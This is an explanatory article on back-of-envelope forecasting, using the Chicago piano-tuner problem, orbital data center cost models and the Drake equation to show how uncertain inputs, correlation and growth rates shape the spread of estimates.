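# Back-of-envelope forecasts of speculative infrastructure, and the comparison with the Drake equation

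## What back-of-envelope models are and why people use them for unbuilt infrastructure

A back-of-envelope model is a calculation with few inputs, most of them rough guesses, meant to come within about a factor of ten of the right answer. Physicists teach the technique as a way to estimate a quantity before anyone measures it. Engineers, investors and policy analysts use it too, and some of them apply it to speculative infrastructure, meaning large physical systems that nobody has built at the proposed scale and that therefore have no record of cost or performance. The Drake equation, a famous calculation of a similar kind in astronomy, multiplies a handful of quantities to estimate how many civilizations in the galaxy humans might detect. Critics have long objected that its result depends more on who chooses the values than on facts about the galaxy.

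Forecasts of infrastructure invite the same complaint, because competent people model the same unbuilt project and reach opposite conclusions. One example is the orbital data center, which would use computing hardware on solar-powered satellites to do the work of a data center on the ground. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, forecasts that orbit will compete with the ground on cost within three to five years if SpaceX's Starship rocket stays on schedule. The consultancy BCG estimates that orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as the ground today, and would still cost about 1.5 times as much after a decade of realistic progress. Bain & Company, another consultancy, starts from a premium of about 50%. Amanda Peterson Corio, who runs data center energy at Google, put the figure at up to 100 times, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*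 (November 2026). Anyone can check the arithmetic in models like these, so the disagreement has to come from the inputs and from each author's choice of which ones to include.

### The piano tuners of Chicago

The physicist Enrico Fermi used to ask his students how many piano tuners worked in Chicago. Nobody in the room knew, and the point of the exercise was that they could get close anyway. NASA has a worked version on a teaching page. Chicago has about 3 million people. If a family averages four members, that makes 750,000 families. If one family in five owns a piano, there are 150,000 pianos. A tuner who services four pianos a day, five days a week, fifty weeks a year gets through 1,000 of them. So:

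3,000,000 people ÷ 4 people per family × 1/5 piano per family ÷ 1,000 pianos per tuner = 150 tuners

This is a pure product, since dividing by four is the same as multiplying by a quarter, so each input is also a factor. The line above leaves out one factor, the number of tunings each piano gets a year. The calculation works only if every piano gets exactly one, which NASA never states. Leaving an input out of a product has the same effect as setting it to one.

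NASA expects the estimate of 150 piano tuners in Chicago to be off by a factor of two or three at most, and certainly by less than a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. The true number should therefore be between 15 and 1,500.

Other people have worked on the same problem. *The art of guessing* (2014), from the University of Cambridge's mathematics magazine *Plus*, gives about 34 tuners. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, in an excerpt from their book *Superforecasting* printed in Outlook Business, get 63, counting pianos in schools and bars as well as homes. An engineering series from the University of Houston puts the number at around 130.

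| Estimate | People | Pianos | Tunings per tuner per year | Tuners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 3 million | 150,000 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Tetlock and Gardner, in Outlook Business | 2.5 million | 50,000 | 800 | 63 |
| Plus | 2.7 million | 33,750 | 1,000 | 34 |

The highest answer is 4.4 times the lowest, almost entirely because of one input. NASA assumes that one family in five owns a piano, while Plus assumes one in twenty. That accounts for a factor of four, and slightly different population figures account for the remaining factor of 1.1. Plus also suggests that the true number is "somewhere over 10 and less than 100", a range that excludes NASA's answer.

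Tetlock and Gardner report that the psychologist Daniel Levitin found 83 listings for piano tuners in the Chicago yellow pages, many of them duplicates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists 350 people who repair and tune instruments in the metropolitan area, but that figure covers every kind of instrument and excludes the self-employed. Neither figure is exactly the number Fermi asked for, but both are well within the range of 15 to 1,500.

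Tetlock and Gardner say the breakdown succeeds because it separates what a person can know from what they must guess, and brings the guesses into the open. Everyday experience also helps, since most people have visited enough homes to doubt that every family owns a piano, or that only one in ten thousand does.

### Point estimates, ranges and distributions

Every number in the table is a point estimate, a single number used in place of an uncertain one. The term applies to whole estimates as well as to inputs. AcqNotes' *Develop Point Estimate and Compare it to an Independent Cost Estimate*, a guide for people who buy large systems for government, describes it as the best guess the data allow, between the best case and the worst.

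Estimators can show their uncertainty by giving a range. Tetlock and Gardner first wrote down limits they were 90% sure contained the truth, 1.5 million and 3.5 million people, and then took the midpoint, 2.5 million, as their estimate. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, asks estimators to give a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum for a cost that is at risk.

The ordinary midpoint works well enough when the top of a range is about twice the bottom, but it misleads when the range covers several orders of magnitude. The ordinary midpoint between 10 and 1,000 is 505, which is about half the upper limit but fifty times the lower one. On a log scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the midpoint is 100, which is ten times the lower limit and a tenth of the upper one. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, which is why people who study products of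 uncertain factors nearly always work on this scale. For a range from one piano per five families to one per twenty, the log midpoint is one per ten, which gives 75 tuners with NASA's other inputs.

The mean and the median can also differ greatly when the values span a wide range. The median is the value with half the cases below it and half above, and the mean is the total divided by the number of cases. In Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, American instrument repairers and tuners earned a median of $42,800 and a mean of $46,250, which is 8% higher because the highest earners raise the mean. For five guesses of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the median is 100 and the mean is 2,222, almost all of which comes from the highest guess. Two people who agree on all five guesses can therefore report figures that differ by a factor of 22 if one gives the median as the "typical" value and the other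 gives the mean as the "expected" value.

A distribution goes further than a range and attaches a probability to each part of it. Two kinds matter for quantities that spread over orders of magnitude:

- In a log-uniform distribution, the logarithm of the quantity is spread evenly. If the number of tuners is log-uniform between 10 and 1,000, it is as likely to be under 100 as over. (Spread the number itself evenly over the same range, and it has a 91% chance of being over 100.) This suits a modeller who claims to know the limits and nothing else.
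- In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm follows a bell curve, so that being too high by a factor of two is as likely as being too low by a factor of two. With a median of 75 tuners and a typical error of a factor of two, about two thirds of the probability lies between 38 and 150, and about 95% between 19 and 300. The mean is about 95, again above the median.

Once every input has a distribution, a computer usually combines them by Monte Carlo simulation. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* describes the procedure for a budget. The program picks a cost at random from each element's distribution, adds up the total, and repeats this thousands of times. For the piano tuners, it would draw a population, a family size, a rate of ownership and a workload, and calculate the number of tuners from them. The results form a distribution, which shows the modeller how often the number of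 tuners fell below 50, for example. This distribution only reflects what the modeller's own ranges imply, because the simulation adds no information about pianos.

### What makes infrastructure speculative

Someone could check an estimate of the number of pianos in Chicago by counting them. Forecasts of unbuilt infrastructure can't yet be checked this way. Examples include orbital data centers; space-based solar power stations, which would collect sunlight in orbit and beam the energy to receivers on the ground; and the hyperloop, which would carry passengers in capsules through tubes with most of the air pumped out.

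Small prototypes of unbuilt infrastructure often exist. In October 2026 Google launched a prototype satellite with four of its AI chips on board. TechRadar reports that it generates about one kilowatt, enough to run one chip at a time, while a large AI campus on the ground draws roughly a million times as much. The prototype can show that a chip works in orbit, but it gives very little evidence of what a system a million times larger would cost. Planned systems are much larger than the prototype. US regulators have cleared SpaceX to launch a million data-center satellites, according to CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* in December 2026.

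Modellers have no record to draw on, so they use engineering targets instead. The middle case in Forethought's model assumes that a launch costs SpaceX itself $100 per kilogram, which in turn assumes about ten flights for each Starship. Forethought reports that in early 2026 SpaceX had not yet flown any Starship upper stage twice. The $100 figure is a goal, so its error depends on whether SpaceX reaches it, whereas the population of Chicago has already been measured with a small error. SpaceX told investors, in share-offering papers that TechRadar quotes, that its orbital data centers might never become commercially viable.

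Such projects also take years, so a modeller who is wrong in 2026 may not find out until the 2030s, and other parts of the comparison change in the meantime. Huxiu's *研究称太空数据中心基础设施成本是地面17倍 经济性存疑* (2026), from a Chinese business site, notes that operators usually replace AI servers after three years and at most after five, whereas engineers design orbital platforms to last ten to twenty. Modelling the platform's whole life therefore requires guessing about hardware that nobody has designed yet.

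### Three kinds of question

People put three kinds of question to these models, and the questions differ a good deal in how much error they can stand.

One kind of back-of-envelope model estimates the size of a quantity. The piano-tuner problem and the Drake equation are both examples. In *Orbital Data Centers*, the physicist Turyshev (2026) calculates how many satellites it would take to carry the growth in American data-center demand between 2023 and 2028. That growth is between 17 and 46 gigawatts of average load, which would require 170,000 to 461,000 satellites at 100 kilowatts each, not counting spares. An error of a factor of two would hardly change the conclusion a reader draws.

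Another compares the costs of two options. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses one to compare data centers on the ground with satellites. The infrastructure of a ground data center costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt of computing power, and a satellite needs about 40 kilograms per kilowatt. Dividing the cost by the mass shows that building and launching the satellite must together cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to match the ground, and less once communications and operations are included. This limit is a break-even value, the value of an input at which the answer changes. The price customers now pay for a dedicated launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit, and it doesn't include building the satellite.

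Rough guesses can establish a gap that wide, but not a narrow one. In Forethought's middle case, a gigawatt of computing in orbit costs $35.0 billion over five years, against $36.8 billion for the cheapest option on the ground. Orbit is 5% cheaper, in a model whose main input has to fall fifteenfold from its present value. A method meant to be right within a factor of ten can settle a comparison only when the options are far apart, and people tend to commission comparisons when they suspect the options are close.

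The remaining question, when something will happen, is the hardest to answer. It requires everything the cost comparison needs, plus estimates of how fast a rocket matures, how quickly factories open and how often each vehicle flies. Forethought's slow scenario puts about 4 gigawatts in orbit during 2031, while its fast scenario has up to 100 gigawatts running by the end of 2030. Published dates therefore vary widely. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that the computing power it launches each month will probably overtake the amount added on the ground around the end of 2028. Travis Beals, who leads Google's satellite project, said in October 2026 that he did not expect orbit to become cheaper than the ground within five years. SemiAnalysis, whose report Huxiu summarises, expects the costs to become equal around 2040. Musk's date concerns quantity and the other two concern cost, so they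 don't strictly conflict, but they are little help to an investor deciding when to build.

### Why people model without data

People usually defend back-of-envelope models by saying that the alternative is worse. Joshua Epstein, who builds computer models of societies, argues in *Why Model?* (2008) that anyone who ventures a projection is already running a model, but typically one with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency. Writing the model down lets other people replicate it, change an assumption and see what happens. This seems right, but it only supports preferring explicit models to implicit ones, and gives no reason to trust the number either produces.

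Epstein goes on to list sixteen reasons for modelling other than prediction, including guiding data collection, bracketing outcomes within plausible ranges and disciplining policy debate. Several amount to finding out what matters. In Forethought's model of data centers in space, the output was by far most sensitive to launch cost, meaning that it changed most when that input changed. Forethought estimated radiators at only 2 to 5% of total cost, assuming lightweight designs that nobody has yet flown at scale, though critics often call cooling the fatal obstacle because a vacuum carries no heat away. If Forethought is right, news about rocket reuse deserves more attention than news about radiators, even for readers who don't believe any of its dates. SemiAnalysis has a longer list of things that must get much cheaper first, including launches, radiators and solar arrays.

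Rough models can also rule things out. Someone who wants to open a shop for tuning equipment in Chicago and needs 5,000 tuners as customers can drop the plan, because every estimate in the table above is lower than that. Turyshev's division similarly rules out general-purpose computing in orbit at today's launch prices. Even if the satellites weighed half as much as he assumes, the launch alone would cost more than the whole allowance.

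People also use models to persuade, a purpose that Epstein does not list. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, takes Turyshev's paper to show that companies are basing entire business plans on back-of-envelope calculations. TechRadar counts orbital computing among the things that support SpaceX's market value of roughly $1.8 trillion. Sceptics use back-of-envelope estimates too. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting on share prices to fall, turned Corio's remark into a cost of $5 trillion per gigawatt. That amounts to multiplying a ground cost of about $50 billion by 100, although Corio had said "up to" 100.

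## How errors combine, and when a few inputs decide the answer

Chanos's $5 trillion figure depends on one uncertain multiplier, so its error is easy to trace. If orbit costs 10 times as much as the ground instead of 100, his figure is ten times too high. Most models have more inputs, and errors in those inputs can offset or reinforce one another depending on how the model combines them.

### Why errors in a product partly cancel

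Suppose a hypothetical model multiplies seven factors, each known to within a factor of 3 either way. A factor with a best guess of 30 could then be as low as 10 or as high as 90. With all seven at the top of their ranges, the answer is 3^7 (2,187) times the best guess. With all seven at the bottom, it is the best guess divided by 2,187. The two extremes differ by a factor of 3^14, or about 4.8 million, and someone who picked inputs to suit a conclusion could reach any answer between them without leaving the stated ranges.

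The span greatly exaggerates the honest uncertainty, because seven errors rarely all point the same way. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log(x₁ × x₂ × … × x₇) = log x₁ + log x₂ + … + log x₇

The variance of a quantity measures its spread as the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If the errors are independent, meaning that the error in one input doesn't help predict the error in another, the variances of the inputs' logarithms add. Seven equally uncertain inputs therefore give seven times the variance of one, but only √7, or about 2.65, times the standard deviation.

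Now suppose the factor of 3 marks a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true value lies above it and a 5% chance that it lies below. If the inputs are lognormal, the width of a 90% range on the log scale is proportional to the standard deviation, so it also grows by a factor of 2.65. The logarithm of 3 is 0.477, and 0.477 × 2.65 = 1.26, which is the logarithm of about 18, so the 90% range of the product is a factor of 18 either way. The top of that range is about 335 times the bottom, far less than 4.8 million times. The chance that all seven true values lie above their upper limits is 0.05^7, or one in 1.3 billion.

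The same steps work for any number of factors. If a modeller knows each of *n* independent factors to within a factor of *f*, they know the product to within a factor of *f* to the power √*n*. *Explicit tracking of uncertainty increases the power of quantitative rule-of-thumb reasoning* (Johnston, Rickett and Jones, 2014) gives this square-root rule for multiplying terms with similar relative spreads. It adds that in cell biology, its subject, the spreads often differ by orders of magnitude, and the rule then fails. The inputs need not be exactly lognormal, because a sum of many small independent contributions tends towards a bell curve, and so a product of many factors tends towards a lognormal distribution. *Charged-Particle Thermonuclear Reaction Rates* (2010) explains this for measurements in nuclear physics.

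Splitting an estimate into more factors does not by itself improve it, because each extra factor adds variance. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* makes this point, and notes that splitting can still help because people's guesses have random errors of their own, which may be smaller for the pieces than for the whole.

Course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (2008) include a simple model of how errors combine. It assumes that people who guess a quantity far outside their experience get the exponent wrong by a third. A single guess at a quantity of 10^12 would therefore be 10^8 or 10^16, a miss of four orders of magnitude. Someone who split the quantity into 16 equal factors would miss each by only a quarter of an order of magnitude. If all 16 errors were in the same direction, they would add up to four orders of magnitude, as bad as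 the single guess. If the directions are random, the typical error is √16 × 0.25, or one order of magnitude, so the whole benefit of splitting comes from errors cancelling. The notes print four random trials and describe such estimates as mostly within a factor of ten. Two of the four miss by a factor of about 32, although over many trials about 79% would come within a factor of ten.

Infrastructure models also add costs together, and errors cancel more in sums than in products. Suppose a project has 100 equal cost items, each typically wrong by 30%. If the errors are independent, the total is typically wrong by only 3%, because overruns on some items offset savings on others. *An Overview of Correlation*, which deals with construction projects, gives the general rule that the relative spread of the total shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of independent items of similar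 size. Multiplying more uncertain factors instead widens the relative range. A launch price that multiplies the mass of every satellite therefore deserves more scrutiny than a cost that is added once.

### One wide input outweighs the rest

Cancellation works best when the inputs are about equally uncertain. Return to the seven factors, and suppose the modeller knows one of them only to within a factor of 100 either way. On the log scale its range extends 2 units each way, against 0.477 for each of the others. Variances go with the squares of these widths, which are 4 for the wide input and 0.228 for each narrow one:

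4 ÷ (4 + 6 × 0.228) = 4 ÷ 5.37 = 75%

The wide input is about four times as wide as each of the other six on the log scale. Variance depends on the square of the width, so the wide input has nearly eighteen times the variance of each of the others. It accounts for three quarters of the total variance, and the others account for about 4% each.

| What the modeller knows about the seven factors | 90% range of the product, either way |
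|---|---|
| All seven to within a factor of 3 | 18 |
| One to within 100, six to within 3 | 207 |
| One to within 100, six exactly | 100 |
| One to within 10, six to within 3 | 35 |

Knowing six of the seven inputs exactly would only halve the forecast's range, from a factor of 207 to a factor of 100. Narrowing the seventh input from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 would help far more, even though it would still be the least certain input. A modeller could therefore spend months documenting the other six and hardly improve the forecast. Two modellers who agreed on those six could still differ ten-thousandfold by choosing opposite ends of the seventh range, and a reader who checked their sources would find six of the seven inputs well supported.

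This share of variance has several names. Hamby's *A Review of Techniques for Parameter Sensitivity Analysis of Environmental Models* describes an "importance index", which is the variance of an input divided by the variance of the output, using logarithms when the model multiplies its inputs. For more complicated models, *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) defines the first-order Sobol' index as the fraction of the output's variance attributable to one input.

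People use the same idea without calculating anything. *The relative range heuristic*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends ranking options by whichever dimension varies most. In its animal welfare example, a large animal might have 10 or 100 times the capacity for suffering of a small one, but small animals are 1,000 or 10,000 times more numerous, so the ranking should be based on the number of animals. The rule saves a lot of work when somebody has measured the dimension that varies most, as with a count of animals. If that dimension is instead the least understood, the ranking depends on the least reliable guess in the model.

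### What prevents errors from cancelling

The square-root rule assumes that errors are as likely to be high as low. If each of the seven factors is instead 1.5 times too favourable, well inside its range of 3, the product is 1.5^7, or about 17, times too favourable. That is almost as much as the whole 90% range that independent errors would produce. A shared bias grows with the number of factors, while random error grows only with its square root, so with more than seven or eight such factors the bias would be larger. One obvious source of shared bias in forecasts of new technology is that the people who know a system best are often building it. GAO's *Assumptions, Sensitivity, and Risk Analysis* warns that a program's advocates tend to underestimate its technical challenges.

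Averaging several people's forecasts does not remove a bias they all share. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with 15 small AI models, which gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions of the piano-tuner type. They split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to a question and a part that varied between answers. The common part made up about 91% of the variance. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model, on the log scale, reduced error by a median of 1.7% relative to a single copy. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. Letting the copies debate removed 93% of the disagreement within a team but left the common error unchanged. Different models also tended to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction. Human forecasters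 may share less error than copies of one model do, but those who all start from SpaceX's published targets still share a lot of it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the targets are right.

Inputs can also move together without any bias. If reusing Starship proves harder than SpaceX expects, launches will cost more, rockets will fly less often and satellites will reach orbit later. A model that treats these as separate uncertainties will too often offset bad luck on one with good luck on another. Smart (2014), in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis*, gives the effect on a total. With *n* items of equal standard deviation *σ* and a correlation *ρ* between every pair, the standard deviation of the sum is

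σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

A correlation of 0 means the items vary independently, and a correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together. Smart calculates that, for a budget with 100 items, assuming independence when the true correlation is 0.2 understates the standard deviation of the total by about 80%. With that correlation, the typical error in the total for the 100 items that were each wrong by 30% rises from 3% to almost 14%. GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* shows that correlation widens a forecast's range without moving its middle. When GAO added strong correlation to a simulation of airframe costs, the median stayed at about $2.61 billion, but the budget needed for an 80% chance of covering the cost rose by $24 million.

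Estimators seldom have data on correlations, so they fall back on a default. Smart, who worked at the US Missile Defense Agency, looked for the default that would do least damage if it were wrong, and the answer depended on how he measured the damage: 0.25, 0.5 or 0.63. A handbook for military and space projects that GAO cites recommends 0.3. The formula also applies to the logarithms of the seven factors, with these results:

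| Correlation between each pair of factors | 90% range of the product, either way |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 99 |
| 0.63 | 575 |
| 1 | 2,187 |

The choice between two reasonable defaults changes the range almost sixfold. Correlation can also be negative, which narrows the range. For instance, heavier satellites may cost less per kilogram to build, so errors in mass and in cost per kilogram would partly cancel.

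Leaving out a factor shifts the answer without widening the stated range. If the seven-factor model needed an eighth factor of one tenth and the modeller missed it, the best guess would be ten times too high, but the reported range would still be a factor of 18 either way. The chance that the truth lies outside that range would rise from 10% to about 37%. Omissions also tend to bias estimates in one direction. Leaving a cost out of a budget always makes the project look cheaper, and leaving a necessary condition out of a product of probabilities always makes success look more likely. GAO notes that a simulation covers only the risks analysts had identified when they ran it, so it does not correct for omissions.

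Finally, the ranges may be too narrow. A statistics blog post, *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), cites an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa in which people gave ranges that should have contained half the true values but contained only a third. GAO reports that experts at best identify 70% of the possible range, and suggests treating their minimum and maximum as the 15th and 85th percentiles. If the errors follow a bell curve, both findings imply that the ranges should be nearly 1.6 times as wide. Widening them by that much on the log scale turns a factor of 3 into a factor of 5.7, and the range of the seven-factor product from 18 into about 100, assuming the errors are still independent.

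### Exponents and growth rates

If a model multiplies by an input that is 10% too high, the answer is also 10% too high. If it cubes that input, the answer is 33% too high, because on the log scale a power multiplies the error by the exponent. An uncertain exponent can change the answer even more. Johnston and colleagues estimate the number of hydrogen ions in a bacterium by multiplying its volume by 10^−pH and a constant. The cell's pH lies between 7.2 and 7.8. Those values differ by only 8%, but they give ion counts that differ by a factor of four.

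A compound growth rate is dangerous in the same way, because the model multiplies by (1 + growth rate) once for every year. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when an industry will reach 1,000 times its size at the start of 2026.

| Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20.5 | mid-2046 |
| 70% | 13.0 | start of 2039 |
| 100% | 10.0 | end of 2035 |

All three rates might seem defensible for a young industry with a short record, and they spread the date over more than a decade. An error in the starting size matters far less. If the industry is half as large as the forecaster believes, the date at 70% growth comes 1.3 years later. Forecasts of the industry's size on a fixed date vary even more. After twenty years, growth of 100% a year produces an industry about 1,250 times larger than growth of 40% does.

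Forecasts of AI show the same effect with real data. METR, a research group that tests AI models, tracks the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated when this length would reach one month of work, or 167 hours. If the length kept doubling about every seven months, as it had since 2019, the 80% range for the date was mid-2028 to mid-2030. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025, based on only seven models, put the date in late 2026 or in 2027. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole record, but 130.8 days from 2023 onwards. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth from one hour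 to 167 takes 7.4 doublings, which is 4.3 years if each takes seven months and 2.2 years if each takes 3.6 months. The 2025 paper attributed most of the uncertainty in its forecast to factors its calculated range did not include, such as future changes in the trend.

Launch prices also depend on a rate of this sort. Analysts often assume a learning curve, on which the price falls by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, each time the total amount produced doubles. Google's paper on orbital data centers, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), applies one to the price SpaceX charges customers. It starts from about $1,800 per kilogram, when SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes in total, and calculates how much more SpaceX must launch before the price reaches $200. Google found that different readings of SpaceX's history gave learning rates between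 18 and 24%, and it used 20%. The same formula gives the other two rows of this table, and the last column assumes the paper's average of 180 Starship launches a year, each carrying 200 tonnes.

| Learning rate | Tonnes SpaceX must launch first | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 860,000 | 24 |
| 20% | 370,000 | 10 |
| 24% | 103,000 | 3 |

A difference of six percentage points changes the tonnage more than eightfold and moves the date from the late 2020s to about 2050. Google warns that the result is also highly sensitive to the starting point. Its stated aim was to show that $200 by the mid-2030s is plausible, and the middle row supports that, but an investor can't tell from the table whether to expect that price in three years or in twenty-four.

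### Comparing two costs that are nearly equal

An error that hardly matters in an estimate of size can reverse a comparison. Suppose a model estimates that option A costs 100 and option B costs 95. If B's true cost is 6% higher than estimated, it is 100.7, and A is cheaper. A 6% error is very small for an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it matters here because the comparison depends on a small difference between two large numbers. The difference is only 5, so each error of 1% in B's cost changes it by 19%.

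Confidence in the comparison should depend on how well the modeller knows each cost. The figures below assume that the errors in the two cost estimates are independent and lognormal.

| 90% range of each cost, either way | Chance that B, at 95, is really cheaper than A, at 100 | Ratio of costs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 1.14 |
| Factor of 2 | 53% | 2.7 |
| Factor of 10 | 51% | 26 |

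A modeller who knows each cost only to within a factor of 10 can do little better than guess which option is cheaper. The last column shows the cost ratio needed for a convincing answer. If both costs are right to within a factor of 2, the ratio must exceed 2.7. Turyshev finds a gap of 3.4 to 13.5 times between today's launch price and the highest price at which orbit would be viable, which would meet that threshold. BCG's forecast that orbit will still cost 1.5 times as much as the ground after a decade would be too close to call.

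Correlated errors make a product more uncertain, but they make a comparison less so. If both options need the same chips, an error in the price of chips raises or lowers both costs together and leaves the difference unchanged. Suppose each cost is known to within a factor of 2. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the costs need to differ by a factor of only 1.4 to show which option is cheaper, compared with 2.7 if the errors are independent. Google's paper relies on this when it leaves chips out of its comparison because both kinds of data center need them. The omission is safe only if chips last equally long in both places and are in use for the same share of that time.

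Google then compares the cost of launching a kilowatt of solar power with that of buying a kilowatt on the ground. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, orbit costs between $810 and $7,500 per kilowatt per year, depending on which existing satellite supplies the ratio of mass to power. American data centers pay $570 to $3,000. Orbit could therefore cost anywhere from about a quarter as much as the ground to 13 times as much. Google concludes only that the two could be roughly comparable, which is a fair reading of ranges too wide to show that orbit will be cheaper.

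The gap is narrower in Forethought's estimate, so an error in even a small part of the cost can change which option is cheaper. In its middle case, orbit is only $1.8 billion cheaper than the ground. Forethought estimates that radiators make up 2% to 5% of the orbital cost. At 2%, they could cost three times as much and orbit would still be slightly cheaper. At 5%, tripling their cost would add $3.5 billion and make the ground cheaper.

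### Sensitive inputs and uncertain inputs

Sensitivity is how much the output changes when an input changes, and uncertainty is how far the input might be from its true value. Hamby follows earlier authors in calling an input "important" only if its uncertainty contributes substantially to the uncertainty of the output. A sensitive input may therefore be unimportant if it has been measured precisely.

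Google's estimate of a Starlink satellite's power multiplies the area of the solar panels (about 105 square metres) by their efficiency (22%), the share of the area that cells cover (90%) and the strength of sunlight in orbit (1.361 kilowatts per square metre), which gives 28 kilowatts. Doubling any of these inputs doubles the result, but some are more uncertain than others. Physicists have measured the strength of sunlight to four digits, so it contributes almost no uncertainty. SpaceX has not published the exact specifications, so Google took the area from outside analyses of the satellites and assumed the efficiency. Published specifications would therefore improve the estimate much more than a better measurement of sunlight.

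In a plain product every factor is equally sensitive on the log scale, so differences in uncertainty alone decide which input dominates. Powers change that. Here is an invented model that raises four inputs to different powers and multiplies the results:

| Input | Power | 90% range of the input, either way | Resulting range in the output | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5% | 16% | 0.2% |
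| B | 0.1 | factor of 100 | factor of 1.6 | 2% |
| C | 1 | factor of 2 | factor of 2 | 4% |
| D | 3 | factor of 3 | factor of 27 | 94% |

Although the output is highly sensitive to A, A adds little uncertainty because its value is well known. B's value is almost unknown, but it also adds little uncertainty because it barely affects the output. The output is highly sensitive to D, whose range would be unremarkable in a model that simply multiplied its inputs but here makes the output uncertain by a factor of 30 either way. If D were known exactly, the output would be accurate to within a factor of 2.3. The answer becomes arbitrary, meaning that it depends mainly on who chose the inputs, only when it is highly sensitive to an uncertain input.

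However, low sensitivity near the best guess can be misleading, because a sum's sensitivity to each item depends on the values chosen. If an item makes up 5% of a total, a 10% error in it changes the total by only half a percent. But if the item turns out to cost 100 times as much, the total becomes about six times as large, and that item accounts for most of it. Hamby warns that sensitivity measured around a single set of values may be a poor guide to how the model behaves far from them. For speculative infrastructure, the true values may well be far from the best guess. Forethought's model is most sensitive to launch cost, and the launch cost it assumes is a goal that SpaceX has yet to reach.

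## The Drake equation and the range of answers it has given

The Drake equation multiplies seven factors together, so the least certain ones determine how uncertain the answer is. Since scientists began putting numbers into it in 1961, they have learned a great deal about three of the factors but almost nothing about the other four.

### An agenda for a meeting

In 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake pointed a radio telescope in Green Bank, West Virginia, at two nearby stars and listened for transmissions. He found none, but the press took an interest, and the next summer J. Peter Pearman of the National Academy of Sciences called him to suggest a meeting on the subject. Drake (2010), in an account written with the science writer Dava Sobel, recalls that the two men could name only ten people, including themselves, who were thinking about such a search.

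Drake had to set the agenda, so he listed what the group would need to know. He tried to rank the topics by importance and couldn't. Then he noticed that they were independent of one another, and that multiplying them gave the number of civilizations anyone could hope to detect. When the meeting opened on November 1, 1961, he wrote the result on the blackboard:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

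N is the number of civilizations in the galaxy that are detectable now. The other symbols, with the values the group guessed, are these:

| Factor | Meaning | Guess in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| R* | Stars that form in the galaxy each year | 1 |
| fp | Fraction of those stars that have planets | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| ne | Planets suitable for life, per star with planets | 1 to 5 |
| fl | Fraction of suitable planets where life appears | 1 |
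| fi | Fraction of planets with life where intelligence evolves | 1 |
| fc | Fraction of those whose inhabitants send detectable signals | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| L | Years for which such a civilization stays detectable | 1,000 to 100 million |

The first six factors together give the number of new detectable civilizations per year, and L is how long each one lasts, so multiplying the two gives the number that exist at any moment. Similarly, if 20 customers enter a shop every hour and each stays half an hour, about ten are there at any moment. This calculation assumes a steady rate of arrival. Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, notes that this is reasonable for the Milky Way, which has formed stars at a fairly even pace for billions of years, but would fail for an elliptical galaxy, where nearly all the stars formed early.

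The lowest and highest guesses give these results:

1 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20

1 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 × 100,000,000 = 50,000,000

In Drake's account, the group simplified the equation further by treating the product of the first six factors as roughly 1. That made N roughly equal to L, or between 1,000 and 100 million civilizations. Otto Struve, the observatory's director, proposed a toast to the value of L. The guesses in the table, however, give a product between 0.02 and 0.5 for those six factors. Rounding that up to 1 raises the answer by a factor of 2 to 50, which must have seemed minor when the guesses for L spanned five orders of magnitude.

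L dominated partly because the group set the factors for life and intelligence at 1, with no range, though nobody had any evidence about how often either arises on other planets. That left L as the only factor that could change the answer much.

### Drake's own answer

Drake gave his later values in *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, an interview with his daughter, the journalist Nadia Drake. He put star formation at 10 stars a year, the fraction of stars with planets at 0.8, suitable planets per system at 3, and the next three factors at 1. He put L at 10,000 years, "somewhere between 1 and a billion". The product is 240,000 civilizations. In the same interview he said there were 10,000, a factor of 24 fewer, because he was still using the shortcut that N equals L.

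Drake's calculation of 10,000 years shows how hard L is to estimate. Humans had been easy to detect for about 70 years, since the first powerful radio transmitters. If every civilization goes quiet after 70 years, L is 70. But L is an average, and Drake pointed out that if 1% of civilizations broadcast for a billion years to help others find them, the average would be 10 million years. He found it "intuitively offensive" that a group nobody had observed should determine the average, so he took the geometric mean, the average on a log scale, and reported that this gives 10,000 years.

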